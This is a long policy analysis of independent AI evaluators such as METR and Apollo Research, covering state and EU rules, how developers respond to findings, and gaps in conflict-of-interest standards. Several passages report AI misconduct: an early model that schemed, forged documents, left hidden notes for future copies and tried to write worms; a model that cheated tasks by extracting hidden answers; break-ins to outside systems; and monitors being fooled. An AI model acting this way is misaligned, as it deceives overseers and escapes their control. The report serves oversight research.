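### How state laws treat independence

California offers an earlier test, because opponents of SB 1047 had attacked the bill over the Center for AI Safety's role in it. If those attacks had discredited outside evaluation itself, Californian policymakers would probably have dropped the idea after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

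The attacks weakened evaluators' standing with governments but did not end it. After vetoing SB 1047, California Governor Gavin Newsom asked academics and policy experts to advise on frontier AI. Their March 2025 draft report recommended third-party evaluations, according to Transformer's *California's surprisingly good AI policy report*. The group compared AI with the tobacco and energy industries, which had known more about their risks than the public did, and argued that outside assessors could have given decision-makers better evidence about those industries.

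Newsom signed SB 53 that September. It requires large frontier developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to report how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model. It doesn't require them to give evaluators access. The law also doesn't define a third-party evaluator, so a grant-funded nonprofit qualifies just as a consultancy on retainer does, regardless of who its donors are. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to resemble the Californian law, also relies on what developers publish rather than on compulsory audits.

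Industry lobbying explains this weakening better than any argument about evaluators' donors. In 2025, for example, IBM asked the federal government to support laws that avoided compulsory third-party audits, a position that applies to any outside auditor, however it is funded.

Another Californian proposal, the 2025 draft of SB 813, would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have gained some protection in lawsuits. The attorney general would have considered each applicant's independence from the AI industry, and could have withdrawn approval if that independence was later compromised.

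METR would have a good case under this test, because it takes no fees from developers and no gifts from their staff, though an opponent could still point to the free tokens it receives. A donor's shares are harder to classify, since a foundation that owns less than 1% of Anthropic is an investor in the industry but not obviously part of it. Whether the shares counted against an evaluator could depend on whether the attorney general agreed with Bass. Apollo Research would have a more straightforward problem, because it sells monitoring tools to businesses that develop or use AI.

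AB 1405, also from 2025, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report misconduct by them. That would have given critics their first place to take evidence against a particular evaluator. But complaints would have had to allege misconduct, and most of the published attacks on METR don't.

Lawmakers drafted all of these texts before September 2026, so the texts can't show any reaction to the attacks on METR. They do show that when lawmakers considered independence, they worried about the evaluator's relationship with the company it assesses.

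### Britain and the European Union

The British government worked with the same evaluators earlier and more closely than the American government did. In September 2023 its Frontier AI Taskforce named ARC Evals, the team that became METR, as a partner, and it added Apollo Research that autumn. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

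British journalists criticised effective altruists' influence on the government's AI plans in the same month that the ARC Evals partnership began, but officials went ahead with the partnership. After Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024, the new government shifted the UK institute's emphasis towards security, as the Trump administration later did with the US centre. METR still counts the institute as a partner and a donor.

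This makes it doubtful that either the critics' charge or a change of government alone is enough to end such a relationship. But Britain's institute has about eight times the American centre's budget and many technical staff of its own, so officials can check METR's work themselves and have less need to judge it by its donors.

METR advises the European Union's AI Office on loss of control, a risk that critics regard as a preoccupation of effective altruists. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already lists it as one of four risks that developers must always assess, along with cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and harmful manipulation. Developers can choose to follow the code to show that they comply with the AI Act.

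The code also requires developers of the riskiest models to bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find qualified ones through an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days. Its definition of an independent evaluator is the fullest official one. An evaluator counts as independent if it doesn't depend on the developer for money, operations or management, and if the developer doesn't control its conclusions.

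A donor-funded nonprofit fits this definition better than most firms do, since neither METR's income nor Apollo's early grant money comes from developers. The weak point is operational dependence, as it is under Anthropic's own test. Donors' shareholdings would matter only if a donor gave so much that the evaluator depended on the developer through the donor. On the known figures, METR isn't close to that.

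A separate rule governs the experts whom the AI Office can appoint to evaluate a model. The AI Act requires members of the scientific panel that advises the office to be independent of any AI provider and to publish a declaration of their interests. The declaration is the best place in European law for a donor's interest to be disclosed, but it applies to individuals. An expert who worked for an evaluator would have to declare their own Anthropic shares, but probably not shares held by a foundation that had given their employer a grant.

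METR helps the AI Office decide how to assess developers, but it also assesses those developers and may one day be among the qualified evaluators that the code requires. This creates a risk that it could recommend methods that only a few groups like itself can carry out. Nobody has shown that METR has done this, and the risk would exist no matter who funded its work.

### Why standing changed where it did

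The White House clearly prefers to leave AI companies in charge. It could have written a test for assessors into the accord or given its own centre the job, but did neither. That preference explains METR's limited formal standing in Washington better than suspicion of its donors does, and it also explains why the government's own testers are in a poor position.

Amodei's proposal probably explains the timing of the unease in September 2026, because officials had no pressing reason to have an opinion about METR until he named it. The change of party in January 2025 explains the earlier shift from safety research to national security, but it can't explain the timing of the unease, because by then the same administration had been in office for 20 months.

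Some specialists favour government testing on its merits. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a plan that would make CAISI's testing compulsory before release and build up private assessors from almost nothing. It argued that with only about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. It also warned that under the plan the evaluator couldn't block a release, and that developers could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. This case against relying on METR doesn't depend on whether METR's donors hold Anthropic shares. But the administration hasn't given CAISI the money to carry out such a plan, so a preference for government testing explains little of what the administration has done.

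METR benefits from a shortage of evaluators. Companies and regulators that want someone to study loss of control have few qualified groups to choose from, which helps explain why METR got work at both Anthropic and OpenAI within weeks of the attacks. If there were 20 such groups, a company could have avoided the argument by choosing a little-known one. The shortage may therefore be hiding some damage to METR's reputation that could show only when it has more competitors.

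Curi's unnamed officials are the strongest evidence that the funding criticism had any effect, and they repeated only the part about closeness to the companies. Apollo has stronger ties to Anthropic's shareholders than METR does, and OpenAI chose both evaluators. But comparing the two can't separate the effect of funding from the effect of publicity, because METR got nearly all the publicity.

Less than three months of public records also can't show decisions that nobody announced. An official who leaves METR off a witness list or decides not to propose a contract doesn't publish a reason. The Hugging Face attack made the effect of the criticism harder to judge, because it increased demand for outside evaluators just as the criticism may have reduced demand for METR in particular. METR could have gained less than it would have without the criticism and still appear unaffected.

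## Whether AI companies accept and act on evaluators' findings

Governments have mostly left AI companies to decide what to do with outside evaluators' findings. Since 2025 Anthropic has corrected factual errors and rewritten arguments after METR raised problems, and it has published Apollo Research's advice not to use an early version of an Anthropic model. There is no clear public case of a company cancelling the release of a finished model because METR or Apollo advised it to.

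### How a finding reaches a decision

The most direct route for an evaluator's findings is the developer's system card. The evaluator tests an unreleased model and sends the results to the developer, which decides how to present them. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo's alignment evaluation takes up less than a page, after about 20 pages of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

METR has more freedom when it reviews a risk report, a document in which a developer argues how much danger its models pose. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the first such review. On 20 August 2025 Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning actions by the model itself that contribute to a later catastrophe. The two sides discussed the draft in a shared Slack channel. METR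 asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, for example that nobody had trained the model to conceal a dangerous ability, and then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic called for volunteers, but METR had completed only one interview by the time it published its review.

Anthropic revised parts of the report after METR asked about one of its claims. Anthropic had told METR that its training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because a model that is penalised for writing down bad intentions may learn to keep them out of its written reasoning, and people who monitor that reasoning will miss them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible.

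METR raised six significant issues and 17 minor ones in an earlier version of its review, but only three significant and nine minor ones in the published version. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems in the meantime, as reviews are meant to encourage, but the public saw a milder verdict than METR's original one.

Preparing evidence for an evaluator can also expose a company's mistakes. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into outside systems during tests, after a search of about 141,000 transcripts. In August, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff collecting transcripts for METR came across a set the search had missed and found a fourth break-in. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

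A company can also ignore an evaluator or never ask for its opinion. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the company's risk reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz noted that the trust had not done so for the August 2026 report and thought it should at least do so next time. Anthropic itself brought in METR.

Reviews often arrive too late to affect a release. The August report covered models up to 15 July. METR published its reviews of two sections 67 and 83 days after the report came out, and by then Anthropic had published a system card for a newer model, Opus 5.5. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar complaint about testing a finished model just before launch. It argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack because the problem arose much earlier in development.

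Even a timely finding may not affect a company's decisions. METR later wrote that when its team tested GPT-4 and Claude in its early days, there was no formal expectation that the findings would inform the decision to release the models. OpenAI also had not given the team the final version of GPT-4. Embedded evaluators solve the timing problem, but Apollo warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that their work "may not amount to much" if developers give the findings little weight when making decisions.

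### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

In its May 2025 system card for Claude 4, Anthropic disclosed that Apollo had tested an early version of Opus 4 and advised against deploying it, either inside the company or to the public. The model schemed and deceived at high rates when deception helped it reach a goal. It forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-spreading computer worms, although these efforts would probably have failed in practice.

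Anthropic did not dispute what Apollo had seen. It attributed the behavior to a known fault in the version Apollo tested, which was too willing to obey harmful instructions from whoever set it up, and noted that most of Apollo's tests told the model to pursue some goal at all costs. Anthropic reduced the fault and released a later version without repeating Apollo's tests on it. It expected the released model to show the behavior somewhat more often than earlier Claude models but far less often than the version Apollo tested.

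Anthropic therefore followed the advice in the narrow sense that it did not release that version. Developers normally keep training early versions before release, so this required little of Anthropic. Delaying the launch until Apollo had tested the final model would have been a much stronger sign that Anthropic valued Apollo's opinion. But Anthropic did make the embarrassing advice public when it could have published a vaguer summary, and it later allowed METR to talk to Apollo about the early version.

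### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In 2026 METR began to show readers more of what Anthropic changed. It received a version of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 dated 11 February and a revised version dated 3 March. METR published a review of each and recommended its review of the February version. Its 2025 review had mentioned the earlier, longer list of issues only in a footnote.

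METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, and found several of the supporting claims weak. It mainly worried that the model might recognise Anthropic's alignment tests as tests and behave better during them. METR also knew of some mild misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic did not have that evidence when it decided to release the model.

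The same thing happened in May 2026 with METR's harshest review, which covered the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR objected to the staff survey, partly because Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

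Anthropic planned changes in response to METR's review, and METR reviewed those too. METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research and new arrangements for reviews and redactions. Anthropic also raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). These changes fit METR's earlier criticisms, but Anthropic may have made them because its models had become more capable.

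METR then reviewed two sections of the August report. The first review covered the misalignment section, which is more than 60 pages long, and was much lighter than the earlier reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal version of the report, in which METR's staff could read Anthropic's argument but not check the evidence behind it. Mowshowitz summed up the review as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk was low. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's comments and kept all its conclusions.

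The second review, in November, also accepted that the risk was low but disputed Anthropic's position on its early warning threshold. That disagreement matters more than the others because Anthropic has tied stronger security and monitoring to the threshold. Anthropic left the question to a later report in its reply, which ETV Bharat reproduced.

Anthropic has been much more willing to improve its reasoning than to change a conclusion when the change would be against its interests. Until November, METR had mostly asked for better reasoning, so the earlier reviews provide little evidence of how Anthropic responds to findings that conflict with those interests.

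### Whether evaluators go easier on Anthropic

The table lists the main assessments published since 2025 in which METR or Apollo judged a model's dangers or a company's argument about them.

| Evaluator and date | Developer | Question | Did the evaluator agree with the company? | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, May 2025 | Anthropic | Is an early Claude Opus 4 fit to deploy? | Apollo advised against it | Published the advice and released a later version |
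| METR, August 2025 | OpenAI | Could GPT-5 cause a catastrophe by acting on its own? | Yes, METR thought it unlikely | Answered METR's checklist of assumptions and released the model |
| METR, October 2025 | Anthropic | Is the sabotage risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 very low? | Yes, with three significant issues | Revised the report before publishing it |
| METR, March 2026 | Anthropic | Is the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 very low? | Yes, but several supporting claims were weak | Revised the report |
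| METR, May 2026 | Anthropic | Is the risk from automated research very low? | Yes, but the report did not adequately support it | Planned changes that left METR's verdict the same |
| METR, June 2026 | OpenAI | Does GPT-5.6 Sol reach the Critical level for self-improvement? | METR thought it did not | Reviewed and approved METR's post |
| METR, October 2026 | Anthropic | Is the risk from misaligned models low? | Yes, with doubts about the methodology | Commented on the review but redacted nothing |
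| METR, November 2026 | Anthropic | Is the risk from automated research low, and the warning threshold uncrossed? | Yes on the risk, doubtful on the threshold | Redacted evidence and promised its own analysis |

In these eight cases, evaluators seem more critical of Anthropic than of OpenAI. Apollo's advice against deployment concerned an Anthropic model, and every published complaint about a company's reasoning concerned Anthropic. But Anthropic gave METR long written arguments, which contain many claims a reviewer can criticize, while OpenAI mainly asked METR to test its models.

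A fairer comparison uses cases in which METR judged both companies on the same practice. In the October 2025 review, METR criticised Anthropic's argument partly because training had put some pressure on the models' chain of thought. In June 2026, when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) praised OpenAI for not training against the chain of thought. METR could easily have avoided this contrast if it favoured Anthropic.

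METR attacked the two companies' monitoring systems and found vulnerabilities at both. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR told donors that its researcher had disabled or fooled Anthropic's monitors "with modest effort". METR thought current models would find the same attack very hard, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes.

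METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much an evaluator's choice to be lenient or harsh can change the result. METR was measuring the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes about half the time, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which produced an estimate of 11.3 hours. Counting it as success would have given more than 270 hours, and excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a plausible range of 13 to 11,400 hours.

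METR published all three figures and considered none of them robust. An evaluator that wanted to make OpenAI look less advanced than Anthropic could have published only the lowest. To judge the model's abilities, METR then relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

METR can test released models without asking the developer, which makes those tests a better basis for comparing companies. But the models are becoming too capable for the tests. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that METR could barely measure Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also say in the title of a November post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". If METR has to supplement its tests with private evidence from the companies, the comparison will again depend on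 what each company chooses to share.

The strongest reason to suspect that METR went easy on Anthropic comes from its review of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report's title page lists Holden Karnofsky, who was married to Anthropic's president and had advised METR, as one of four main authors. METR's website still listed him as an adviser in September 2025, while METR was working on the review. An appendix to the review describes METR's process at length but doesn't mention him. METR did disclose that a few of its staff had commented informally on earlier drafts, so it was partly judging a document that its own people had helped to improve.

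There is no sign that this relationship changed the conclusion. METR published the three significant issues it raised, including the objection that Opus 4 might hide bad intentions without writing them down. The conclusion was probably right, since nobody has traced a catastrophe, or anything close to one, to Opus 4. But an auditor in a similar position would at least have had to disclose the relationship to readers.

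Eight cases are too few to settle whether evaluators favour Anthropic, since two harsh reviews of OpenAI would reverse the pattern in the table. The companies also helped choose the cases. A company that expects a bad review can decline to ask for one, and Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review in October 2026. If a company had vetoed an earlier review, the public might never have learned that it existed.

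METR also agreed with the company about the overall level of risk every time. If the models really were low-risk, an honest evaluator and a compliant one would have reached the same verdict. Their verdicts would differ only if a model posed a serious danger or a company underestimated one. The closest case is the November disagreement over Anthropic's threshold, in which METR contradicted the company.

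The table has no rows for Google or Meta. METR's best-known work on their internal models is its first *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which also covered OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the report, any of the four companies could have withdrawn partway through, and each could redact or anonymise non-public information about itself. METR mentioned a redaction only when it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. These terms probably persuaded all four companies to take part, but they prevent readers from ranking the companies by how risky METR found them.

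### How rival developers regard the evaluators

Anthropic's rivals have more reason than anyone else to object if an evaluator favours Anthropic. Their choices of evaluator are more informative than their public statements, which mostly praise outside testing in general terms.

OpenAI chose METR for its first embedded assessments two months after Anthropic's chief executive named METR as a suitable evaluator. It also chose Goodfire, in which Anthropic had invested. OpenAI evidently didn't think that ties to Anthropic, its closest competitor, disqualified an assessor. It gave METR less access than METR had proposed, but it also restricted the other three assessors, so it probably didn't do this out of distrust of METR in particular.

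OpenAI and Apollo had worked together before the four-month assessment that began in November 2026. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they had studied training methods meant to stop models from scheming and how models behave when they know someone is testing them. In the assessment, Apollo will examine, among other things, whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert human control. Apollo's experience should help it find problems, but it may also be judging methods that it helped OpenAI test.

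In a footnote about OpenAI's approval of the June post, METR explained that OpenAI's reviewers were supposed to look for confidential information, and that METR had not changed its conclusions, takeaways or tone at their request. OpenAI would still have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public could rely on.

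Google and Meta both shared sensitive material with METR for the Frontier Risk Report. METR gave each company a private report. The company then approved which non-public evidence could appear in the public version, but had no editorial control over that version. Google also named Apollo among the outside groups that had assessed its Gemini 3 model in November 2025.

xAI is the exception. It did not take part in the Frontier Risk Report, and it isn't among the companies that METR thanks for free access to models. It has, however, used Epoch AI and agreed to testing by the American government's centre. xAI may have avoided METR because of its ties to Anthropic, or because it has less interest in this kind of testing. The proposal by its founder, Elon Musk, that AI companies review one another's models makes the first explanation a little less likely, since someone who worried mainly about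 competitors' influence would hardly ask competitors to do the reviewing.

The clearest complaint from within the industry came from unnamed AI executives, who told Axios that evaluators were too close to the top companies. These executives could work for a company that uses METR, or for a smaller developer that thinks the largest ones get friendlier treatment.

Giving METR access mainly shows that a company trusts it to keep secrets. A developer that shares its training data with METR needs to know that METR's staff at Anthropic won't see or repeat it. The developer has much less reason to care whether METR is too lenient with Anthropic, as long as METR is equally lenient with everyone. If METR's judgements began to hurt one company's sales and help another's, the losing company would have a strong motive to complain about METR's ties, and the complaint would need checking like any other.

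## Disclosure rules for evaluators and their gaps

Outsiders checking an evaluator's ties to an AI company have to rely largely on what the evaluator discloses. NPR reported that no uniform set of rules covers evaluators' potential conflicts of interest, so evaluators have written their own. METR has a conflict-of-interest policy for its staff, and the AI Evaluator Forum has a standard, AEF-1, that any third-party evaluator can adopt. Both deal fairly well with what an evaluator's employees own and do now, but less well with jobs that employees have just left or may soon take, and with what donors own.

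### METR's policy

When METR assesses a company's risks, its staff must "write down the full details of any potential conflict(s)" of interest among the people doing the work, and how each of them contributed. They then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read all this would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

The test's main strength is that it has no fixed list of interests. A job offer, an old friendship or a spouse's shares all count if they would matter to a reader. Staff also have to consider each person's role, because a conflict matters much less for someone who set up the servers than for someone who drafted the conclusions.

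But METR's staff have to guess what an outsider would think. Many people in this field have worked, studied or lived with employees of the companies they assess, so a tie that would surprise an outsider can seem ordinary to them. METR could reduce the problem by showing the written account to a few people with no connection to AI safety and asking for their reaction.

METR's staff only imagine publishing the full account. METR promises to mitigate conflicts where possible and to disclose in its reports any it has not mitigated. Mitigation could mean taking someone off the assessment, asking a colleague to repeat their analysis, or having them sell shares, as Beth Barnes did with her OpenAI shares. METR's public summary of the policy does not name any tie that automatically disqualifies someone, and METR does not promise to tell readers about a conflict it believes it has dealt with.

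The test concerns staff, so it doesn't cover donors. METR's rules on donors are a stated aim to have broad and independent funders and a ban on gifts from employees of frontier AI companies. Neither requires METR to mention in an assessment that one of its donors owns part of the company being assessed. Some of the relevant facts may also be secret, because METR sorts information about its funding and its relationships with AI companies into the same six confidentiality levels it uses for unreleased models.

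The test also doesn't cover advisers. Staff could have applied it correctly to METR's review of the Anthropic report that Holden Karnofsky co-wrote without mentioning that he had advised METR.

METR has been more thorough in disclosing what the companies can do to its reports. In an appendix to its May 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, METR explains that it had signed a nondisclosure agreement with Anthropic, and that Anthropic checked the text before publication but redacted nothing. METR also disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but had allowed METR to say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if it never appeared. METR said it wanted to limit companies to redactions in future.

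### AEF-1 and the open letter

The Forum, an association of evaluators chaired by Conrad Stosz of Transluce, wrote AEF-1, "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations". Evaluators therefore set the standard that applies to them, as accountants and doctors have often done. AEF-1 is voluntary, and an evaluator that falls short of it mainly risks its reputation.

The document sets conditions on independence, access and transparency, and ends with a checklist that evaluators can fill in and publish. METR has published completed checklists for its Frontier Risk Report and its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. The access conditions cover time, including the guideline of at least 20 business days.

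Section 2.2 is one of the two independence clauses in AEF-1 that matter most for funding. It requires that the system provider, AEF-1's term for the developer, "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". An evaluator can therefore take fees, as long as they don't give the developer control. Apollo Research would find a stricter rule hard to accept, because its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly for their work and points to larger, well-established industries as the model.

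Section 2.4 requires that the evaluator has "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". More specific questions follow, including about competitors that own shares in the evaluator and staff who also work for the developer or its direct competitors. Because these questions are much narrower than the general requirement, an evaluator can answer them all truthfully and still leave out a potential conflict that the general requirement covers.

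The Forum's open letter on embedded evaluators is about what developers should do. Its signatories want frontier AI companies to "rely on evaluators that are meaningfully independent". This condition applies when a company chooses an evaluator, before there is any report in which to disclose a conflict. Some of the signatories' other conditions, such as full editorial control for the evaluator and no significant other business with the developer, go further than AEF-1's clause on control.

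Even Transluce, the Forum's leading member, has accepted less than the letter calls for. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so it lacks full editorial control over its work with OpenAI. Transluce may have reasoned that limited access was better than none, but a company can now cite its terms when another evaluator asks for better ones.

Joe Bak-Coleman criticized the phrase "meaningfully independent" on 28 November 2026, in a post about the Forum members' ties to AI companies and their donors. In response, some people involved in the project referred him to AEF-1. He read it and published a second post on 3 December, calling the standard "Swiss cheese".

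He complained that AEF-1 runs to about 19 pages, while the conflict-of-interest policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors takes about one. The comparison is unfair because AEF-1 also covers access and transparency. His criticism of its references is stronger. He counted 39, nearly all about AI and about a third to the authors' own work. Medical researchers have debated industry funding for decades, but AEF-1 seems to draw on little of that experience.

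Bak-Coleman illustrated the gaps with a story about the rag dolls Raggedy Ann and Andy. The siblings start an AI company, and their father invests in it. Andy gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluator funded by their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, Ann offers him a job at four times his salary, with new shares to replace the ones he gave up. Andy also worries that a harsh report would mean no more invitations, so he writes a favorable one and takes the job. Bak-Coleman claims that no specific question in AEF-1's checklist would catch any of this.

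The claim is only about the checklist. Andy would still violate AEF-1, because he would breach the general duty in section 2.4 several times. But people filling in a form tend to answer only the questions on it, so gaps in those questions still matter.

### Past jobs and job offers

The employment question in section 2.4(5) is whether staff working on the evaluation "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no.

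Research journals usually require authors to disclose competing interests from the past several years. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) covers the 48 months before submission. The standard disclosure form for medical journals covers 36 months for most interests and has no time limit on support for the submitted work.

Either rule would have covered the cases that Bak-Coleman found. In September 2025, Tom Cunningham posted about his move from OpenAI to METR, which published the Frontier Risk Report in May 2026. Luke Hewitt's consulting for OpenAI contributed to an August 2024 system card, less than 36 months before he worked on Transluce's report about the same model. One sentence in each report would have told readers about the connection, though it wouldn't have shown that either man was biased. The lack of disclosure is Bak-Coleman's strongest objection and the easiest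 one to fix.

A journal's disclosure rule mainly covers what has already happened, so job offers are harder for it to cover. An offer that arrives during the research falls within PNAS's 48-month disclosure period, but an author might not yet consider it an interest. Other publishers avoid this doubt by listing anticipated employment.

Financial auditors have a stricter rule. Under the American accountants' professional code, an auditor who discusses working for a client has to tell the audit firm and leave the audit until the talks are over. When a METR evaluator was in job talks with Anthropic in 2026, METR disclosed the talks in its report even though its checklist answer was "No". The general duty to disclose therefore covered talks that the specific checklist question missed. But METR disclosed them only in the report, while the accountants' rule would have removed the evaluator when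 the talks began.

Barring staff with conflicts of interest from an evaluation, as accounting rules do for audits, would be harder for METR than for a large accounting firm, which can easily find another auditor. Only some of METR's small staff can judge how a developer trains its models. As a compromise, someone with a conflict could explain what they know to the team but not write or approve conclusions.

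### Competitors, family and friends

Section 2.2 bars control by the developer under evaluation but not by its rivals. As Bak-Coleman observes, Anthropic could control an evaluator that assesses OpenAI without breaking that clause. Section 2.4(3) would require the evaluator to disclose any shares Anthropic held in it, but the evaluator could still call its work an independent evaluation.

This gap matters more for tests of released models, which an evaluator can run without the developer's permission, than for embedded work, where a developer would probably refuse to let in an evaluator that its rival controlled. The Forum could close the gap by adding "or its direct competitors" to section 2.2, wording that section 2.4(5) already uses.

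The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have a rule for conflicts of interest on the panels that write their medical guidelines. A member with a tie to a company whose product competes with one under discussion can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations concerned. This keeps the member's knowledge available and gives their interest less weight in the result.

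Bak-Coleman's complaint about family and friends is fair, but established rules are often vague here too. The direct shareholdings of a spouse, equivalent partner or dependant are easy to define, but a sister's shares, like Ann's, fall outside that category, as does a close friendship. MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* (2025) defines a conflict of interest broadly enough to include "other personal considerations", but requires staff to avoid or mitigate only financial conflicts. The medical editors accept that personal relationships, rivalries and intellectual beliefs can also be conflicts, but leave authors to judge which to mention.

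AEF-1's treatment of friendships is therefore much closer to normal practice than its treatment of recent jobs. Organizations can still disclose personal ties, as Open Philanthropy did in 2017 for a grantmaker with ties to OpenAI employees. An evaluator could disclose its staff's relatives, housemates and current or recent partners at the company, and leave out looser friendships, which are common in a small field.

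### Future access

Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 "cannot address" an evaluator's hope of future access, which may lead it to write a gentler report. He is largely right, because the hope isn't a form of organisational or financial control, and disclosing it would tell readers very little when nearly every evaluator wants to be invited back.

OpenAI's agreement with Transluce shows how the prospect of further access can give an evaluator an incentive to soften its findings. The first assessment lasts six weeks and has limited access. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI and Transluce also intend to carry out a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with more models, deeper access to OpenAI's alignment tests and information about how results affect release decisions. Transluce will therefore write its first findings before the access it most wants is guaranteed. OpenAI may simply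 want to start small, and there is no sign that Transluce has softened anything. But even full compliance with AEF-1 wouldn't remove the incentive.

A contract could set the terms of an evaluator's access to models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) proposes that the terms, duration and renewal of access be put in writing, shared with participants and set for several years. The paper is about joint testing exercises between countries, where access can also be uncertain. It found that Kenya got access to models through one exercise, with no published terms on how long that access would last or whether it would continue. The paper treats independence as depending on who controls the models, computing power and money, as well as on the evaluator's own character.

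If Anthropic promised METR three years of access that it could end only for stated reasons, such as a leak, a harsh report in the first year would not put that access at risk until the third. But the evaluators would grow more familiar with the staff they assess, a risk that *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends reducing through rotation. The paper also recommends that the agreement between evaluator and developer cover conflicts of interest, and warns that a developer with too much control over evaluators' access or notes could undermine the assessment's credibility.

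### Donors' shares

Bak-Coleman's last objection is that AEF-1 allows donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The two relevant clauses support him. Section 2.2 covers control by the developer, so it doesn't apply to a foundation that owns less than 1% of Anthropic. Section 2.4(3) covers only companies that own part of the evaluator, and a nonprofit evaluator has no shares to own. Only the general duty to disclose relevant conflicts could cover the donor, and an evaluator might sincerely believe that a donor's investments are irrelevant to its tests.

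Medical journals' disclosure rules have much the same gap. Authors must name whoever paid for their work, but they don't have to find out what shares a charitable funder owns. The standard medical disclosure form therefore would not reveal the tie that most concerns critics who want evaluators to follow medicine's example. It would require authors to disclose METR's free tokens, because it covers equipment, materials and services they receive.

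An evaluator may not know what its donors own. Good Ventures' tax filing doesn't name its Anthropic shares, and a pooled fund may have hundreds of contributors. Asking every contributor would be impractical, but an evaluator could ask donors who provide more than, say, 5% of its yearly income whether they hold a significant stake in any company it assesses.

In 2024, 5% of METR's income was about $680,000. The $548,000 recorded for METR through the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025 would probably fall below such a threshold, so Jaan Tallinn's Anthropic investment would not be disclosed. METR's share of the Audacious award would be far above it, and METR would have to ask which donors paid. Good Ventures' grants to Apollo in Apollo's first years would almost certainly exceed it too. The rule would therefore draw attention to the evaluators with the strongest ties to Anthropic's shareholders,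 and METR, which has received most of the criticism, might have little to report.

Some proposals would limit donors directly instead of requiring disclosure. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* suggests that no single funder should be the "linchpin" of an evaluator and that AI companies should hold no seats on its board. These limits would protect evaluators better than disclosure, but new organisations would struggle to comply. Apollo began with a single large grant, so a strict rule might have prevented its founding.

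Organisations in the field disagree about whether to accept gifts from people who work at AI companies. METR refuses them, while AVERI, which promotes outside audits, has accepted them. AVERI's co-founder Miles Brundage presented the gifts as a good sign. "These are people who know where the bodies are buried," The Decoder quoted him as saying. He may be right about the donors' motives, but readers need to know how much each donor gave and where they work to judge whether one company's staff could influence AVERI's work.

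### A worked example

Suppose a nonprofit evaluator spends $10 million a year, including $4 million from a foundation that also owns $3 billion of shares in the developer the evaluator is testing. Five analysts work on the assessment for eight weeks. In the fifth week, the developer offers one of them a job that includes shares, and she says she will think about it.

Under METR's policy, staff would have to write down the offer and what she had contributed. If she was drafting the conclusions, a reasonable reader would surely trust them less. The evaluator could take her off the work and have a colleague redo her part, and might then decide that the conflict was mitigated and need not be disclosed. The process would not cover the foundation, because it is not a member of staff.

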